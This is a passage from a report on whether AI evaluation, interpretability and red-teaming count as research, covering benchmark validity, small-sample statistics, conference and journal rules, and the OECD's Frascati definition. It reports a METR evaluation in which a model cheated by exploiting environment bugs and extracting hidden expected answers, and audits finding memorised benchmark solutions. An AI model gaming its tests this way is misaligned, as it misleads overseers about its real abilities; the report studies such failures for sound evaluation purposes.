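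Wallach and colleagues also answer the objection that evaluating AI is not social science, arguing that these systems do human tasks among people, so measuring many of the relevant concepts is a new type of social science. If so, evaluation is research, but it is less obvious that it is *machine learning* research. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how social scientists emphasise construct validity, while tests designed by computer scientists tend to measure things that are easy to count, such as correct answers on an exam. But borrowing a method does not move a study into another discipline, and Wallach and colleagues want machine learning researchers to learn from social scientists rather than hand the work over to them.

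In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading machine learning and language-processing conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, though nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect).

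Bean and colleagues' worked example is GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems. A model can get a problem wrong because it misreads the question, reasons badly or makes an arithmetic mistake, and the score does not show which. When other researchers wrote new questions of the same kind, models did significantly worse on them, probably because they had seen the originals in training. Bean and colleagues still judge the benchmark generally valid for school mathematics, but they are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning.

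All 445 papers had passed peer review, so conferences sometimes accept benchmark papers as research without requiring evidence that the benchmark measures what it is said to measure.

### What a score of 70% can support

Even a valid benchmark's score is uncertain if the benchmark has few tasks. Suppose the model in the hypothetical pre-release evaluation solves 70 of the 100 tasks. If those tasks are like a random sample from a larger pool, the standard error of the score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 61% to 79%.

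A rival model scores 76%. Its advantage is 6 points, but the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 6.3 points, so the evaluators cannot tell the models apart. To get a 6-point gap to the 95% level with a separate sample of tasks for each model, they would need

n = (1.96 / 0.06)² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.24) ≈ 420 tasks per model.

Even this is optimistic, because if the true gap is 6 points, the observed gap will be smaller about half the time, and the evaluators will miss it. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 850 tasks per model.

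Giving both models the same 100 tasks can make it much easier to tell whether a difference in scores is due to chance. Suppose the first model solves 70 tasks and its rival solves 76. If the rival solves all 70 of those tasks and six more, a result that lopsided would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. But if the rival solves 16 tasks that the first model fails and fails 10 that the first model solves, chance could easily explain the difference.

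All of this is textbook statistics, and someone who sees evaluation as testing could fairly say that evaluators need better laboratory habits rather than a new science. It is harder to justify the assumption that the tasks are a random sample from some larger pool. Bean and colleagues found that only 17% of benchmarks used any random sampling. Evaluators cannot use a formula to decide which pool their 100 tasks represent, or whether anyone should care about that pool.

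### Two cases where the design decided the conclusion

SWE-bench Verified shows how a statistically convincing gain can still mislead. The benchmark has 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model reads a description of each problem and must change the code so that it passes tests the model has not seen. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as more reliable than the benchmark it came from, because three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

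In the six months before February 2026, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9%. With 500 problems, a gain of that size passes the test above. But OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) concluded that such gains had stopped reflecting real improvements in ability. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected working programs because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned.

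The auditors picked problems that a model had struggled with, so the 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark. It comes to about 82 problems, or at least 16% of the 500. The auditors also found that every leading model they tested could reproduce details of some problems or their original solutions, which suggests that the models had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. Flawed tests lower scores and memorised answers raise them, so there is no simple way to correct an old score.

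OpenAI competes on this benchmark and has an interest in how people judge it. But the problems are public, so others can check the examples, and the research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. A script can run the benchmark, but the audit produced more general knowledge about how public material contaminates tests and how automatic scoring goes wrong.

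In the second case, an evaluator found the problem during its own test. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR used an existing set of software tasks, but Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

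| How METR treats cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts Sol's standard result of 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. The rule for handling cheating therefore affects Sol's ranking as well as its score.

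Someone who sees evaluation as testing might reply that METR could have applied its standard rule, reported 11.3 hours and stopped. A rule agreed in advance does protect against picking a convenient answer. But counting a run that ends in cheating as a failure ignores that the model might have been able to do the task honestly, and counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. METR called none of the figures a robust measurement. It still judged, from other scores OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

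METR notes that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. The arrangement gave METR less independence than people expect of a test laboratory, and less freedom to publish than academic researchers usually want.

### What a red team can discover

Most safety benchmarks test for problems that their designers already know about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 170 did this, while only two looked for behaviour that nobody had foreseen. Of the 210, 79% relied mainly or entirely on pass–fail rates, which are a poor guide to risk unless one knows how often the situation arises. In one benchmark, Claude 3 Haiku failed to refuse 4.9% of hateful or toxic requests.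 Such requests made up about 0.14% of a collection of real conversations, so Yu and colleagues estimate that about 7 in 100,000 queries would lead to this failure.

Red-teamers look for failures that a fixed test would miss, which gives them a better claim to be discovering something. Their discoveries may still apply only to the system in front of them. If 12 of the 400 attempts in the hypothetical red-team exercise succeed, the testers have found up to 12 faults in one chatbot, which the developer can now fix. Finding these faults is useful and may take great skill, but it is testing rather than research.

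The work would, however, be engineering research if one of the testers invented a new way of searching for faults and showed that it found more faults than existing methods, or different ones, in the same time on the same systems. A new interpretability tool that outperforms existing ones is the same kind of research.

She would need a further study to draw a conclusion about a whole class of systems, such as that larger models reveal private data more often than smaller ones. She would have to test many models of different sizes in the same way and rule out other explanations, such as differences in training data. The 400 logged attempts might suggest such a hypothesis but could not confirm it, because they all concern one chatbot.

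Attack success rates can make it look easier than it is to generalize from results on one system. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines when such a rate can count as a measurement of how safe a system is or how effective an attack is. Suppose two teams test the same chatbot, and each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success. A team that reports the share of successful attempts will get about 1%, while a team that makes 50 attempts at each goal and counts the goal as reached if any of them works will get about 39%.

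*Comparison requires valid measurement* also notes that automated red-teaming is hard to distinguish from benchmarking. Once researchers fix the list of goals and the scoring rule, anyone can repeat the exercise.

### Critics of red-teaming and their remedies

The main published criticism is that red-teamers do not agree on what red-teaming involves. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) examined case studies and earlier publications and found that the procedure was unstructured, its scope was undefined, and there was no standard for what a team should report. Companies were also often vague about what they did with the findings. The paper warned that companies could use red-teaming as a stamp of approval, saying they had done it without revealing what they found or fixed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) still described a lack of consensus on scope, structure and criteria for judging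 the work.

This criticism weakens the case for calling red-teaming either testing or research, because testing needs an established procedure and research needs a record that other people can check. An exercise that lacks both is a poor example of testing or research, even if it finds serious faults.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) replies that computer security already has a suitable model, and that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of that field. Security red teams agree with the host organisation on goals, a threat model, rules of engagement and reporting requirements. The team has to demonstrate a weakness and make a fair case for how serious it is, and the host has to work with the team on a remedy. Adopting these practices would answer much of the complaint about reporting. It would also give security professionals a strong claim to jurisdiction over the work, in Abbott's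 sense. But a confidential report that leads to a repair can be excellent security practice without adding to public knowledge.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) calls AI red-teaming a new discipline within the field of testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It accepts that the discipline has no coherent theoretical foundation, but finds that existing practice shares the aim of covering as many of a system's possible harms as the team can. It proposes public exercises to widen that coverage. More participants would probably find more kinds of fault, but their results would be no easier to compare unless they also agreed on what counts as a successful attack. The work on attack success rates addresses that problem, and of these remedies it best supports the claim that red-teaming can be research.

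### Whether a safety benchmark measures safety

A benchmark can have many sound questions and still measure the wrong thing. One worry in AI safety is that a model may get a better "safety" score just by becoming more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a test for this. Its title refers to the practice of presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability and rescaled each benchmark to have the same average and spread. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most. Model i's capability score is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of rescaled scores, with one row for each model, and PC₁ is the list of weights. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the chat models'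 scores.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. They called any correlation below 40% low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
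| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting harmful requests written to evade refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

Higher scores always mean safer behaviour here, so a negative correlation means that more capable models did worse. Around half of the benchmarks studied correlated highly with capability. The choice of metric could matter as much as the topic. For calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, one common measure had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and another only 20.1%.

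Based on these results, Ren and colleagues define AI safety, as a topic in machine learning research, as a set of goals that researchers can separate empirically from general gains in capability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini define the field by its aim, so a project could count as AI safety under their definition but not under this one. Ren and colleagues complain that deciding whether an area is relevant to safety is "often sociological rather than scientific", because work by a safety team or a famous safety researcher gets the label by default. They call alignment theory, which reasons from abstract arguments about future risks, a counterproductive guide for research, and want to replace it with empirical measurement. Hendrycks, the critic of mechanistic interpretability, co-wrote the paper.

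A high correlation does not prove that a benchmark measures only capability. The companion post, *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, advises researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger will not solve. A commenter objected that newer models tend to be more capable and also to have had more safety training, which could produce the correlation. Someone could also lower it by choosing models that had received special safety treatment. One co-author agreed that the figures depend on the models chosen and do not establish a cause, but defended them as a practical starting point. The post also limits the test to benchmarks that developers try to improve on, which excludes diagnostic benchmarks that check whether a model has reached some threshold of ability. METR's test of Sol is closer to the diagnostic kind, and its close connection with capability is the reason for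 running it.

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) surveyed 40 benchmarks for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools. It found broad coverage of risks but immature methods, and some early evidence that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran four such benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. Its main metric is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are correct. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models with valid results.

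Wang and colleagues also found that the safetywashing test can give different answers for the same benchmark. R-Judge's balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, had a correlation of 0.71 with a standard test of general knowledge. The share of safe records that a model correctly passed had a correlation of only 0.16 across 20 models. Across the first nine models, that correlation was 0.85, and anyone who stopped there would have dismissed the metric. An apparent trade-off between two of the benchmarks also disappeared when the number of models rose from seven to 18.

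Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark and describe their analysis as exploratory, so their correlations may not hold for other models either. A funder that wanted to use the safetywashing test to decide what counts as safety research would first have to choose a metric and a set of models, then repeat the test as new models came out.

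## The written rules of conferences, journals and preprint servers

Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which decide what counts as research by a looser method than Ren and colleagues' test. Organisers publish a call for papers with a list of topics and some criteria, and authors judge whether their work fits before submitting it. Three of the most prominent conferences are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). All three accept work on interpretability and evaluation, and NeurIPS also explicitly invites work on red-teaming, but their conditions vary considerably.

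### Topic lists

ICML's 2026 call for papers lists ten topics. One is evaluation, with methodology, replicability and validity among the examples. Another is "trustworthy machine learning", which covers interpretability, safety, reliability, fairness, privacy and robustness. For 2027, ICLR has separate topics for "visualization or interpretation of learned representations" and "datasets and benchmarks", but it groups safety with fairness and privacy under "societal considerations".

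NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* listed evaluation as a topic, with almost the same examples as ICML's, and placed interpretability and safety under "social and economic aspects of machine learning". NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026*, which covers the main track, names none of the three.

| Call for papers | Interpretability | Evaluation | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Under trustworthy machine learning | Its own topic | Under trustworthy machine learning |
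| ICLR 2027 | Its own topic | Datasets and benchmarks | Under societal considerations |
| NeurIPS 2025, main track | Under social and economic aspects | Its own topic | Under social and economic aspects |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Not named | Not named | Not named |

Red-teaming appears in none of these lists.

The same hypothetical circuit study would therefore have fallen under learned representations at ICLR, trustworthiness at ICML and the social side of machine learning at NeurIPS in 2025. ACL, the language-processing conference, avoids this problem by giving interpretability its own track.

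The apparent demotion of interpretability and safety in the 2026 NeurIPS call can largely be explained by a change in how topics are listed. The 2025 list had 12 broad topics with examples in brackets, and interpretability and safety appeared only as examples. The 2026 list has 21 topics and almost no examples, so fairness and privacy disappeared too. Both lists are explicitly incomplete, and both calls invite in-depth analysis of existing methods that gives new insight into their limitations or behaviour, which fairly describes much interpretability work. Evaluation differs because it lost a full topic and the organisers had somewhere else to put it.

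### How benchmarks got their own track

The other place was a track that NeurIPS had created five years earlier. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, reported that fewer than five accepted papers a year at recent NeurIPS conferences focused on proposing new datasets, and only about ten a year systematically compared algorithms across a wide range of datasets.

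Vanschoren and Yeung blamed incentives. Researchers tested their methods on a handful of popular datasets because a record score on one helped get a paper accepted. Work that used less familiar, real-world data was harder to publish, so the field valued it less. Reviewing guidelines that made sense for papers about algorithms also did not suit papers about data. NeurIPS used double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities, but dataset creators often cannot move their data to an anonymous website. Reviewers of a dataset also need to check things they would not check for an algorithm, such as how its creators collected the data, whether it is biased and whether it will stay available.

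Benchmark papers were already eligible for NeurIPS before 2021, but the conference published no more than about 15 a year. In the first call for the new track, the organisers told authors that they could still submit such papers to the main conference (NeurIPS, 2021). The figures do not separate papers that reviewers rejected from papers that nobody submitted. A call for papers is good evidence of what authors may submit and some evidence of what the organisers want, but it doesn't show how reviewers will judge the papers.

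The founders responded by changing both the criteria and the reviewers. They promised reviews as strict as the main conference's, from a committee that included experts on dataset curation and ethics as well as machine learning. Reviewers would know who the authors were. Authors had to explain how they had collected their data, how people should use it and who would maintain it. Audits of existing datasets and systematic analyses of existing systems on new data were in scope from the beginning. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* that the track accepted 174 papers in its first year, about 15% of them on meta-analysis, ethics or explainability.

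The founders called the track an "incubator", and at first it had its own deadlines and a separate volume of proceedings. By 2025 it had the same deadlines as the main conference, and in 2026 its papers appear in the same proceedings, with double-blind review as the default. So far, NeurIPS has changed its written rules to bring the track closer to the main conference, whereas the nanotechnology founders Tao and Varshney describe ended up shutting newcomers out.

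### From benchmarks to evaluation

In 2026 the organisers renamed the track "Evaluations & Datasets" and widened its scope. The track's chairs gave their reasons in a post, *Introducing the Evaluations & Datasets Track* (NeurIPS, 2026). They wrote that the choice of what to measure and how to interpret the result often affects a paper's conclusions as much as the model's design does. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol illustrates this. The chairs concluded that evaluation should be "a scientific object in its own right", which researchers can study and improve, rather than just the last step in a paper about something else.

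NeurIPS defines evaluation as the processes, practices, tools and resources for making evaluative claims about AI systems. Its examples include datasets, benchmarks, metrics, user studies, auditing and "red-teaming methods". The track's call for papers defines evaluation slightly differently, by the purposes of testing, stress-testing, auditing, comparing and interpreting AI systems. An interpretability researcher could cite the word "interpreting" to argue that their work qualifies, but nothing else in the call concerns the insides of models. Red-teaming has a stronger case, because the call lists it, next to user studies, as a kind of evaluation that authors may conduct and submit.

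For this track, the chairs also dropped the usual requirement that a paper introduce a model or "beat a baseline", meaning outperform an existing method. They welcome negative results and criticism of existing benchmarks. Authors must instead explain what claims their work supports, under what assumptions, and with what limitations. A large collection of data with no stated problem or use would probably be out of scope. Casper's standard for interpretability tools is nearly the opposite, because it judges a tool by whether it beats the alternatives.

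The new requirement addresses the lack of evidence for construct validity that Bean and colleagues found in many benchmark papers. But an author can meet the requirement by stating what a benchmark is supposed to show. Reviewers decide whether the author must also provide good evidence.

NeurIPS has published detailed guidelines for those reviewers, who judge quality, clarity, significance and originality, as main-track reviewers do. A paper can be original without a new method if it exposes a failure or evaluates an existing method in a way that teaches readers something. Authors also pick one of eight contribution types, and the guidelines explain how the four criteria apply to each. For a new benchmark, reviewers ask whether another team could run it from the description in the paper. For an audit of an existing evaluation, they look for systematic analysis and reject "superficial observations".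 This category seems to be meant for work like OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

Red-teaming comes under "Human-Centered and Interaction-Based Evaluation". Reviewers check that the paper clearly describes the study design, what participants had to do, and how the researchers selected them and judged the results. Reviewers must also see documents showing approval from an institutional review board (a committee that checks the ethics of research on people) or something equivalent, and confirmation that all participants received fair pay.

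In effect, the guidelines treat red-teamers as the subjects of a study. That makes sense when a company pays crowdworkers to draw hateful text out of a chatbot, but it is an odd fit for security professionals doing their usual job. It does not suit automated red-teaming, where a program writes the attacks and there are no participants to pay. The type's description of originality is also narrow. It mentions new ways of evaluating how people interact with AI and new insights into the limits of human judgment, but not the discovery of a new weakness in a model. The organisers ask reviewers to treat the types as a guide and not as rigid labels, so a surprising weakness could still count.

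### How the organisers sort borderline papers

An author can submit a paper to only one NeurIPS track and cannot move it afterwards. The organisers may reject a paper without review if they think it is clearly in the wrong track. They have therefore published examples of well-known papers with the track each would belong to, and these examples are more informative than the track definitions.

*A choice of contribution types* (NeurIPS, 2026) introduced five contribution types for the main track. Most papers should be "General". "Theory" is for proofs and theoretical analysis, and "Use-Inspired" is for work shaped by the needs of a particular application. "Concept & Feasibility" is for a highly original idea that is too broad to validate in one paper. "Negative Results" is for papers whose main contribution is understanding why something fails or cannot be done. Reviewers use the same form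 for all five but interpret the criteria differently for each type, and the bar for originality and significance is high for the last two.

The ImageNet paper clearly belongs in Evaluations & Datasets because its main contribution was a dataset, a large collection of labelled images for training and testing image classifiers. *Segment Anything* (2023) also introduced a dataset, but it focused on the model trained on that dataset, so the organisers would send it to the main track as a General paper.

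Two papers on fairness are harder to classify, because both are largely theoretical and concern how to judge a system. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011), by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues, defines fairness towards individuals mathematically and gives an algorithm for improving it. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, proves that an algorithm cannot in general satisfy several reasonable criteria of fairness at once. The organisers assign Dwork's paper to Evaluations & Datasets because it mainly defines a new metric. They assign Kleinberg's to the main track as a negative result, because it rests on a proof rather than on experiments. They admit that someone with a paper like Dwork's could reasonably consider the main track.

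By the organisers' reasoning in these decisions, a conceptual AI safety paper that defines what it means for a model to deceive a user would count as an evaluation paper if it turned the definition into a metric, even if it reported few experiments. Without the metric, the author would have to submit it elsewhere.

None of the examples is mainly about interpretability or red-teaming. The closest to a circuit study is probably *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), which investigated whether the small parts of a neural network that remain after most of its connections are removed could learn a task when trained alone. The organisers class it as General because it is empirical rather than theoretical. A 2016 paper, now classed under Negative Results, is also related. It used experiments and theory to argue that the usual explanations of why models work on new data could not account for the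 success of deep networks. Both papers helped people understand networks, and the organisers count them as ordinary main-track research.

The NeurIPS (2026) FAQ gives a hypothetical example in which a team tests language models on legal tasks, such as interpreting statutes and predicting case outcomes, and has expert lawyers assess the answers. If the main contribution is the evaluation and what it shows about the models' reliability, the authors may choose the Evaluations & Datasets track. If the tests mainly serve to motivate and validate a new way of adapting models to law, the paper belongs in the main track. The same experiments can therefore be evaluation research or support for a different kind of research, depending on how the authors frame the paper. In ambiguous cases, the organisers advise authors to choose a track according to how they want reviewers to judge the paper.

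### The three invented cases under these rules

The circuit study is eligible at all three conferences. At NeurIPS it would be a General paper in the main track. No rule requires a comparison with a simpler method, though a reviewer could ask for one. ICML asks for "original and rigorous research of significant interest to the machine learning community", with reproducible experiments behind any experimental claim and an account of how the work differs from earlier studies. The two people would have to persuade reviewers that a finding about one behaviour of one model is of significant interest. They could look for the same circuit in other models, or show that their finding contradicts something researchers believed. If they discovered that a popular method of finding circuits gives misleading answers, the paper could count as a negative result, or as an evaluation paper if it was mainly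 about how to test such methods.

The pre-release evaluation would go to Evaluations & Datasets. Running existing tasks on a new model can be in scope, because the call includes benchmarks on existing datasets. But authors have to explain how their work improves the evaluation of AI systems, and a table of scores on 100 tasks doesn't do that. The group could add an analysis of how much the result depends on the scoring rule, or of which conclusions a sample of 100 tasks can support.

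Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle. If the group wrote the 100 tasks itself and they are a main contribution of the paper, reviewers must be able to see them, and the group must publish them by the time it submits the final version. NeurIPS lets authors keep some test data private so that models cannot train on it, but the public part must be the main contribution. An evaluator who keeps all 100 tasks secret for good scientific reasons would struggle to meet this rule. If the developer keeps the report confidential, the group has nothing to submit at all. The review schedule is another obstacle, since authors had to submit papers for the 2026 conference by 6 May and wait until 24 September for a decision. The model might have been on sale for months by then.

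By contrast, the red-team exercise does not need a new method, because reviewers in this track accept new insight from an existing one. The organisers would need a question that the 400 attempts could help to answer. For example, they could recruit five testers with a background in computer security and five without, define a successful attack in advance, and ask whether the two groups found different faults. With only ten testers, the answer would be tentative. The organisers would also need the ethics documents and the confirmation of fair pay. Review boards normally approve a study before it starts, so a company that ran the exercise as routine testing could find it hard to turn the results into a paper later.

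If they published the log of attempts as a dataset, they would have to document its biases and any sensitive information in a standard machine-readable format. The successful attacks in the log might help people misuse the chatbot. NeurIPS permits restricted access to data when necessary for the public good, but only through an established procedure open to a large section of the public. The organisers cite the way researchers get access to sensitive medical data as the model. A promise to share the log with trusted researchers on request would not be enough.

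ICLR's organisers also warn first-time authors that a typical paper involves much more work than a course project, and much more than any current AI agent could do on its own. Five days of testing would look like too little work by that standard, although the analysis might take months.

Workshops, which take place alongside the main conference, are easier to get into. ICML and NeurIPS both let researchers present work at a workshop without published proceedings and submit it to the main conference later. In July 2026 ICML hosted the second Workshop on Technical AI Governance Research, which covers evaluations, safeguards and controls on access to AI systems. Its organisers say the field lacks "a consistent, dedicated venue for sharing research". The NeurIPS track weakens that claim a little, but governance researchers may want readers who care about policy as well as measurement.

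### Position papers

Much conceptual work on AI safety reports no experiment or proof. ICML and NeurIPS both accept such work as position papers, which argue for a view about what the field should do. Wallach and colleagues' paper on measurement is one example.

NeurIPS's 2026 call for position papers accepts arguments based on reasoning, experimental evidence, syntheses of the literature and methods from other disciplines. Authors must take a position that they can summarise in under three sentences, and show why it should interest some part of the conference's community. Claims about machine learning systems must be based on technical research, however urgent the topic. Literature reviews and papers that clearly fit another track are out of scope, and authors must submit a short statement explaining why their paper does not belong in another track.

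This rule makes the track useful to philosophers but narrower than it first appears. An argument that interpretability researchers should adopt a particular account of belief would fit, but an analysis of the word "deceive" that recommends nothing might not, unless the author used it to take a side in a current debate. The organisers' examples include a paper arguing for the fairly abstract claim that probabilistic modelling is sufficient for causal inference, so the bar for counting as a position is probably low.

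NeurIPS's 2025 call for position papers, its first, contrasted them with "research track papers", which implied that a position paper was not research. The 2026 call contrasts them with papers in "other NeurIPS tracks" and says that reviewers will assess all of them for novelty, rigour and significance. The change may be only editorial, since the organisers have not said that they changed their view of what counts as research.

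In *What's new for the Position Paper Track*, NeurIPS (2026) reported that many people saw a bias against technical topics in 2025. The organisers thought this was partly because authors had submitted papers that only promoted their own method, many of which the organisers rejected without review. They also suspected that reviewers leaned towards certain kinds of expertise, and now plan to recruit from a pool shared with the other tracks. The 2025 rules may have contributed too, since they described position papers as generally having "wider scope than any individual area". The new call explicitly welcomes papers for specialised groups. The organisers acknowledge that the boundaries between tracks "are still forming".

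### Journals with and without a novelty test

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) is a journal that accepts papers throughout the year. Its *Acceptance Criteria* set two requirements: the claims must have accurate and convincing evidence behind them, and some of the journal's readers must be likely to find the clearly communicated findings interesting. The editors deliberately avoid the words "significant", "impactful" and "novel". A reviewer who is unsure whether anyone would be interested should assume that someone would.

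Authors can close a gap between claims and evidence by claiming less, so the gap need not lead to rejection. The two people with the circuit study could claim only to have found the components behind one behaviour in one model. A reviewer could not reject the paper merely because that finding is modest, but the pair would still have to show that other researchers could learn something from it.

The editors illustrate their standard with two kinds of replication. A class report that reruns a published study may teach the students a lot, but it can fail the second question if it offers no insight that generalises. A systematic study of the published method's robustness can pass if it has practical lessons for other researchers. This resembles the distinction between testing and research in this report's working definitions, and it would apply equally well to evaluation.

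TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* cover interpretability, evaluation and red-teaming without using AI safety terms. The journal accepts new approaches to understanding learning systems, methods for assessing performance on new tasks, and reproductions of earlier results. It also publishes surveys, which the NeurIPS position track excludes. Editors recognise importance separately from acceptance by awarding certifications to some accepted papers, and some certified papers are eligible for presentation at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR.

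The *Acceptance criteria* of the *Journal of Data-centric Machine Learning Research* (DMLR) require a contribution to "meet a significance bar with respect to its scientific value". A sound but modest benchmark could therefore meet TMLR's standard and miss DMLR's. Novelty and significance are requirements of particular venues, not of machine learning research as such, so a red-team report can't be ruled out as research just because it contains nothing new.

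### The rule for preprints

Many papers reach readers through the preprint server arXiv before any reviewer has approved them. arXiv's moderators do not review papers in depth, but they decide which kinds of document to accept. According to *Policies for specific content types*, they typically reject opinion pieces, proposals for future research, course projects and very short work.

In 2025 arXiv began requiring computer science review articles and position papers to come with proof that a journal or conference had accepted them after peer review. The Decoder reports that arXiv was responding to a large number of such papers, many of them generated with AI, and that its volunteer moderators could not keep up. 404 Media quotes arXiv's complaint that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies". The formal policy stayed the same, since review and position papers had never been among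 the official content types and moderators had accepted them at their own discretion.

Ordinary research papers are unaffected, including studies of technology's effects on society. The circuit study could therefore go on arXiv as soon as its authors finish it, and so could an evaluation or red-team study written as a research article. A philosopher's argument about what such studies can show could go on arXiv only after a conference or journal had accepted it.

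This rule gives the organisers of position-paper tracks more power. A rejected experimental paper can still go on arXiv, where other researchers will find it and can cite it, but a rejected position paper has to go on a personal website, a forum or another server. Conceptual work in computer science therefore faces a requirement that experimental work does not, and some of the field's influential writing is conceptual. The rule wasn't aimed at AI safety, and arXiv's moderators made no judgment about whether philosophy is research.

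### Who writes the rules

Researchers in the field write nearly all of these rules. Five chairs signed the announcement of the Evaluations & Datasets track, and one of them, Joaquin Vanschoren, co-founded its predecessor in 2021. TMLR has three editors-in-chief, who serve renewable terms of up to five years, and a larger group of action editors, who decide on individual papers.

The people who write the rules usually write papers too, and those who study evaluation have something to gain when a leading conference declares it a scientific object. Gieryn's work gives a reason to notice that interest, but the interest does not make their argument wrong. Anyone can check the rules by comparing one year's call with the next. Within a year, NeurIPS removed evaluation from its main list and rewrote the scope of another track around it, and its chairs did not need a funder or a government to agree.

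### Venues for alignment

People who find the existing headings unsuitable can also start their own venue. The best-established example is the Special Track on AI Alignment at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The track has a separate issue in the 2025 conference proceedings, and it returned in 2026. For 2027, AAAI lists it as one of three technical tracks, alongside the main track and one on AI for social impact.

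Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces part of the 2026 call, which describes the aim as ensuring that the goals and actions of increasingly capable systems match human values. The organisers write that this requires researchers to understand the risks and find ways to reduce them. The call defines the track by the purpose of the work, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety, so the motive behind a circuit study could decide whether it belongs in that track or the main one. AAAI covers all of artificial intelligence, so publication there does not by itself show whether the work is *machine learning* research.

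An alignment journal is also in preparation. *An Alignment journal coming soon* promises rapid peer review of foundational research that, in the founders' view, existing venues serve badly. They plan to pay reviewers, name them, and have them write a summary for readers. A later post, *An Alignment journal features and policies*, says the journal will favour "scientific and conceptual understanding" over capability gains achieved by pushing up benchmark scores. It also says that academic venues can be slow and opaque, and that internet forums lack depth and do not certify good work in a way outsiders can recognise.

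The Alignment journal's plans would suit both Gao's ambitious interpretability and conceptual work that NeurIPS accepts only as position papers. The founders describe the plans as a starting point that the editors may change. According to *The Alignment journal organization personnel and scope*, the journal's parent organisation is Principles of Intelligence, and it also has an advisory board. One member of the board may agree to hear complaints against the senior editors.

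## The written rules of funders, statistical offices and the law

A government that counts research spending, or gives tax relief for it, needs a definition of research that a firm's accountant can apply, whereas a conference can accept a paper without one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, has published such a definition for more than half a century. Statisticians now use the version in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, a guide to measuring research and experimental development (R&D).

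### The five Frascati criteria

The OECD defines R&D as creative and systematic work that people undertake to increase the stock of knowledge or to devise new applications of it. A project must meet five criteria, all of them, at least in principle:

1. Novel. The project aims at new findings. A university project should seek something entirely new, whereas a firm's findings only have to be new to the firm and not already in use in its industry.
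2. Creative. It aims at concepts or ideas that improve on existing knowledge, which rules out routine changes. A new method for a common task can qualify.
3. Uncertain. At the start, nobody can say precisely what the outcome will be, or how much time and money it will take to reach the goal.
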